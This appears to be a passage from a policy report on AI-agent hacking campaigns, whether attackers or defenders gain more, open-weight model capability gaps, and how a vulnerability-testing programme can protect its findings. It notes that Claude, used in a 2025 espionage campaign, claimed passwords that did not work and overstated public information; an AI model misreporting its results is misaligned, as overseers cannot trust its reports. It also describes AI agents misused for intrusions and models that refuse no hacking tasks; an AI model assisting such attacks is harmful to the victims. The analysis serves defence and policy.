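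By September 2026, Anthropic had found state-sponsored groups, criminals and lone activists running attacks in this way. A Chinese-speaking espionage group that included two undergraduates used teams of AI agents against about 50 organisations and broke into at least three of them. Another attacker targeted about 30 AI companies in roughly four days by repeating one successful attack with small changes. Criminals also used AI agents to do nearly all the work of breaking into a software supplier and taking data belonging to about 200 of its customers.

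The campaign with the most separate targets, which came to light in October, used Cairn, a free AI penetration-testing tool. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Man Hires Swarm of AI Agents to Go on Epic Hacking Spree*, reports that a Chinese-speaking hacker sent agents against more than 1,200 online shops and broke into sites belonging to over 100 companies, spending about $50 in tokens for each success. Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026) puts the total cost at a few thousand dollars, or a few dollars for each site attacked. Some of the break-ins may have been shallow. The tractor maker John Deere found no indication that the hacker had reached sensitive information, and the appliance maker SharkNinja said that its affected site held none.

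Two of these campaigns have enough published figures for a rough success rate:

- the espionage group with two undergraduates: at least 3 of 50 = 6% or more
- the hacker using Cairn: about 100 of 1,200 = 8%

An assessor who found nothing at 92% of organisations might worry about coverage. The hacker got more than 100 victims from the other 8%.

Governments are also reporting AI attacks. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) describes the country's first five confirmed attacks using AI agents. Four succeeded, including two against critical infrastructure. Failed attacks are less likely to be noticed, so these figures may overstate the success rate. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that Britain's NCSC has seen such attacks increase across several sectors since September.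 An AI tool called Artex was reportedly behind a break-in at the European Commission in October.

The published cases are not a representative sample. Anthropic can see only misuse of its own models and chose its most notable cases to publish. AWS learned so much about the FortiGate attacker because that person left plans and victims' data on a public server, and investigators could watch the Cairn users for a similar reason. More careful attackers may have avoided notice.

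### Do defenders or attackers gain more?

Defenders have permission, so their agents can work openly, try as often as the budget allows and use models that AI companies withhold from the public. They can read private source code and know which servers hold patient records. They can also repair a flaw, which stops every attacker from using it. For example, Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that one release of Firefox fixed 271 vulnerabilities that an early version of Mythos Preview had found.

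Lacking permission does hold attackers back. None of the break-ins in Anthropic's September report involved its Mythos or Fable models. The NCSC also finds that current attack tools are noisy and so easy to detect, though it warns future tools may be stealthier. But noise helps defenders only if someone is monitoring the network with suitable tools. AISI's basic alerting system flagged nothing when an agent attacked its own cloud platform, and many small firms have no monitoring at all.

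The FortiGate attacker needed only weak passwords on login pages that anyone could reach, so keeping source code and inside knowledge private protected the victims less than it might have. An attacker on the internet starts from the same position as the agent in Scan for Good and can find the same forgotten keys and open databases.

Defenders' biggest advantage is that they can repair flaws, but attackers can use a published patch to find the flaw and attack anyone who has not installed the patch. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* reports that Mythos Preview built working exploits from 8 of 18 Firefox patches. The model also built 8 exploits from 21 patches for the core of Windows, without access to the source code.

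A model that anyone can download can do some of this too. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 turned Firefox fixes into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were already public, but users had not yet received the update. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* explains that Mozilla normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months to protect people who update slowly. This protects them less than it used to if a model can work out the flaw from the fix.

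In *Offense at Scale*, the security company Irregular argues that attackers gain more, because many organisations have relied on "attacker scarcity", meaning that skilled attackers were rare and had better targets. A software company with 50 employees might have been safe, even with poor defences, because no expert would spend weeks on it. When an attempt costs a few dollars, an attacker can afford to try that company as well. Irregular works on AI security, so it stands to benefit from this argument, but the attack on 1,200 online shops fits the argument well.

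Irregular also points out that an attacker can concentrate on the weakest point, while a defender has to protect everything. A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a company has 20 flaws that an outsider could use to break in, and an attacker's agent has a 10% chance of finding and using each one:

- no repairs: chance of a break-in = 1 − 0.9²⁰ = 88%
- 10 flaws repaired: 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65%
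- 16 flaws repaired: 1 − 0.9⁴ = 34%

Repairing half the flaws reduces the chance of a break-in by only about a quarter. However, the calculation assumes that the attacker is equally likely to find each flaw. Attackers who use similar models will tend to find the same flaws as the company's own agent, so repairing those should help more than calculated.

Attackers also don't have to rate the severity of every flaw or explain it to an engineer. They still have to check their results. In the 2025 espionage campaign, Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, or presented public information as an important discovery. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. But checking is easier for an attacker, who can try the password and drop any lead that looks doubtful, while a defender who does the same may leave a real flaw in place.

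David Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defences are not yet mature enough to rely on. He seems right about organisations that are slow to make repairs, but attackers so far have not needed new kinds of flaw. Martin reports that the NCSC thinks good basic security would have prevented nearly everything it has seen. AWS likewise found that the FortiGate attacker mostly failed against patched systems and moved on to easier ones. An assessment followed by prompt repairs would therefore probably have protected many of the victims.

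### How long can restricted access protect defenders?

Restricting the strongest models gives defenders a head start until a similar model is available for anyone to download. The developer of a downloadable model can't monitor how people use it, ban criminals or withdraw it, and users can remove its safeguards. Some of these models refuse very little even before users modify them. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the hacking tasks that the non-profit SaferAI gave it.

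In July 2026, AISI estimated that the best downloadable models were four to seven months behind the best restricted or commercial ones at hacking. The estimate comes from two kinds of test:

- On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February, a gap of four months.
- On simulated networks, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025, a gap of almost seven months.

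AISI considers the result from the simulated networks weaker evidence because it is based on only a few networks. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025.

In October, Epoch AI estimated from its own index of cyber ability that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind. AISI used different tests, so the two estimates don't show that the gap has widened since July. Earlier results had suggested that GLM-5.3 had almost closed the gap. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that it scored 84.5% on a test of finding known vulnerabilities, ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, though it trailed both at developing exploits.

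Anthropic's first partners got access to Mythos Preview in April 2026. If downloadable models trail restricted ones by four to seven months, as AISI estimates, an equivalent would be downloadable between August and November. AISI warns that its estimate can't be used to predict whether downloadable models will match Mythos Preview, which was an unusually large advance. Still, defenders' head start from Mythos Preview is probably nearly over, and any further protection depends on newer restricted models.

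Defenders can't spend the whole gap searching. If the gap is six months and an organisation takes one month to get access, one to search and check the findings, and two to write the repairs, its customers have only two months to install them. Hospitals reportedly take an average of 491 days to apply critical updates to equipment, more than twice the largest current estimate of the gap.

Attackers can also steal access to commercial models. In *"Black October" for AI Developer Platforms*, Read and McCarthy (2026) report that at least nine companies serving AI developers disclosed security incidents in October. Thieves took keys that let them use AI models at the owners' expense. In one case, they used a stolen key to make about 800,000 requests in 30 hours, and roughly 90% succeeded. They had first tested which models the key could reach, and every one they tried worked except Claude Fable.

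Anthropic describes another attacker who tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model and failed every time. In these cases, restrictions kept attackers away from the strongest models but not from other capable commercial ones. A stolen key doesn't remove a model's safeguards, so a downloadable model may still be more useful for some attacks.

### Should researchers publish their testing tools?

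Lin and colleagues published the code for ARTEMIS, the agent they tested on a university network, to give more defenders access to AI security tools. This is a reasonable aim, since a small testing firm may not be able to build a good scaffold itself. Publication also lets other researchers repeat the experiment and look for mistakes, which they can't do when a vendor keeps its code secret. Keeping one tool private may also achieve little when attackers can download several others.

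The NCSC's findings support both sides. It reports that the tools don't let attackers do anything a typical attacker couldn't already do, but that AI agents make the attacks faster, cheaper and more thorough. It also finds that many of the tools in use were originally meant for authorised testing. It names six tools (Artex, Cairn, PentAGI, RedAmon, Xalgorix and Darkmoon), but not ARTEMIS.

The best argument against publication is that a scaffold may supply what an unskilled attacker lacks. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and concluded that the most dangerous users were no longer distinguished by technical skill but by how well they organised AI to do the work. A good scaffold does much of that organising. Anthropic also found that public tools such as PentAGI reproduce much of the scaffold behind the 2025 espionage campaign. The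 FortiGate attacker's plans referred to academic work on AI hacking agents, so at least some attackers read published research.

A charity with no IT staff can't run ARTEMIS safely or fix the vulnerabilities it finds, while a criminal doesn't need permission or a repair team to use it. Publishing a complete, easy-to-use attack tool therefore probably helps criminals sooner than it helps the smallest organisations. There is a stronger case for publishing parts that mainly help defenders, such as triage modules, test networks and methods of measuring coverage.

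Researchers could also give a new tool to vetted testers before publishing it. Z.ai did something similar with GLM-5.3, releasing the model for download only after two weeks of safety testing with selected security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Open-source maintainers took about two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw from Project Glasswing, so such a short delay would have left users little or no time to install the patches.

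### How can a programme protect its findings?

A central list of unrepaired flaws would save an attacker the work of searching. Criminals already look for such information, and Anthropic reports that one attacker appeared to collect bug bounty submissions while researching specific targets. Testers can also expose findings by accident. In *Inside Cairn*, Snorre Fagerland (2026) found more than 20 Cairn control panels on the open internet that probably belonged to malicious users. Fagerland also found a considerable number of apparently legitimate tests, whose exposure may have put the testers' clients at risk.

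The most effective protection is to keep fewer findings for less time. In the earlier example of 10,000 organisations, a programme produced about 450,000 findings. If it spread the work evenly over a year, the number in storage at any moment would depend on how long it kept each one:

- kept for 180 days: 450,000 × 180 ÷ 365 = about 222,000
- kept for 30 days: 450,000 × 30 ÷ 365 = about 37,000

Short retention is safe only if the organisation receives its findings promptly and keeps its own copy. The programme should report a critical flaw as soon as someone confirms it, without waiting for the final report. It should send the details through a secure channel to a contact it verified in advance, because an email to a general address could expose the details. If many organisations use the flawed software, the programme also has to tell its maker privately.

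Once the organisation has the report, the programme can delete the exploit, any captured passwords and the exact location of the flaw. It can keep the type of flaw, its severity and the repair date, which are enough for most statistics. A hash of the original report, like those in Anthropic's public ledger, would later prove that nobody had changed the organisation's copy. The organisation would need to keep the steps to repeat the attack until it had tested the repair.

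Storing records separately limits what a thief can learn from one break-in. One database can hold the organisations' names and contacts, while another holds the technical details under random codes. A third system, with tighter access, holds the list that matches codes to names. The programme also has to remove names, web addresses and machine names from the technical details, since any of these could identify the organisation without the list.

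Encryption makes stolen files unreadable without the key. Each organisation's findings should have a separate key, so that one stolen key exposes only one organisation, and the keys should be stored on a different system from the findings. But encryption doesn't stop a thief who logs in as a member of staff, because the system decrypts files for authorised users. Staff should therefore be able to open only the cases they are working on, and an unusually large download should trigger an alert.

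The programme's logins to the organisations' systems need even more protection, because a thief could use them without exploiting any flaw. The theft of 200 customers' data through one software supplier shows how much damage a single shared point of access can do. Temporary accounts limit this risk, because a stolen login stops working once the test ends.
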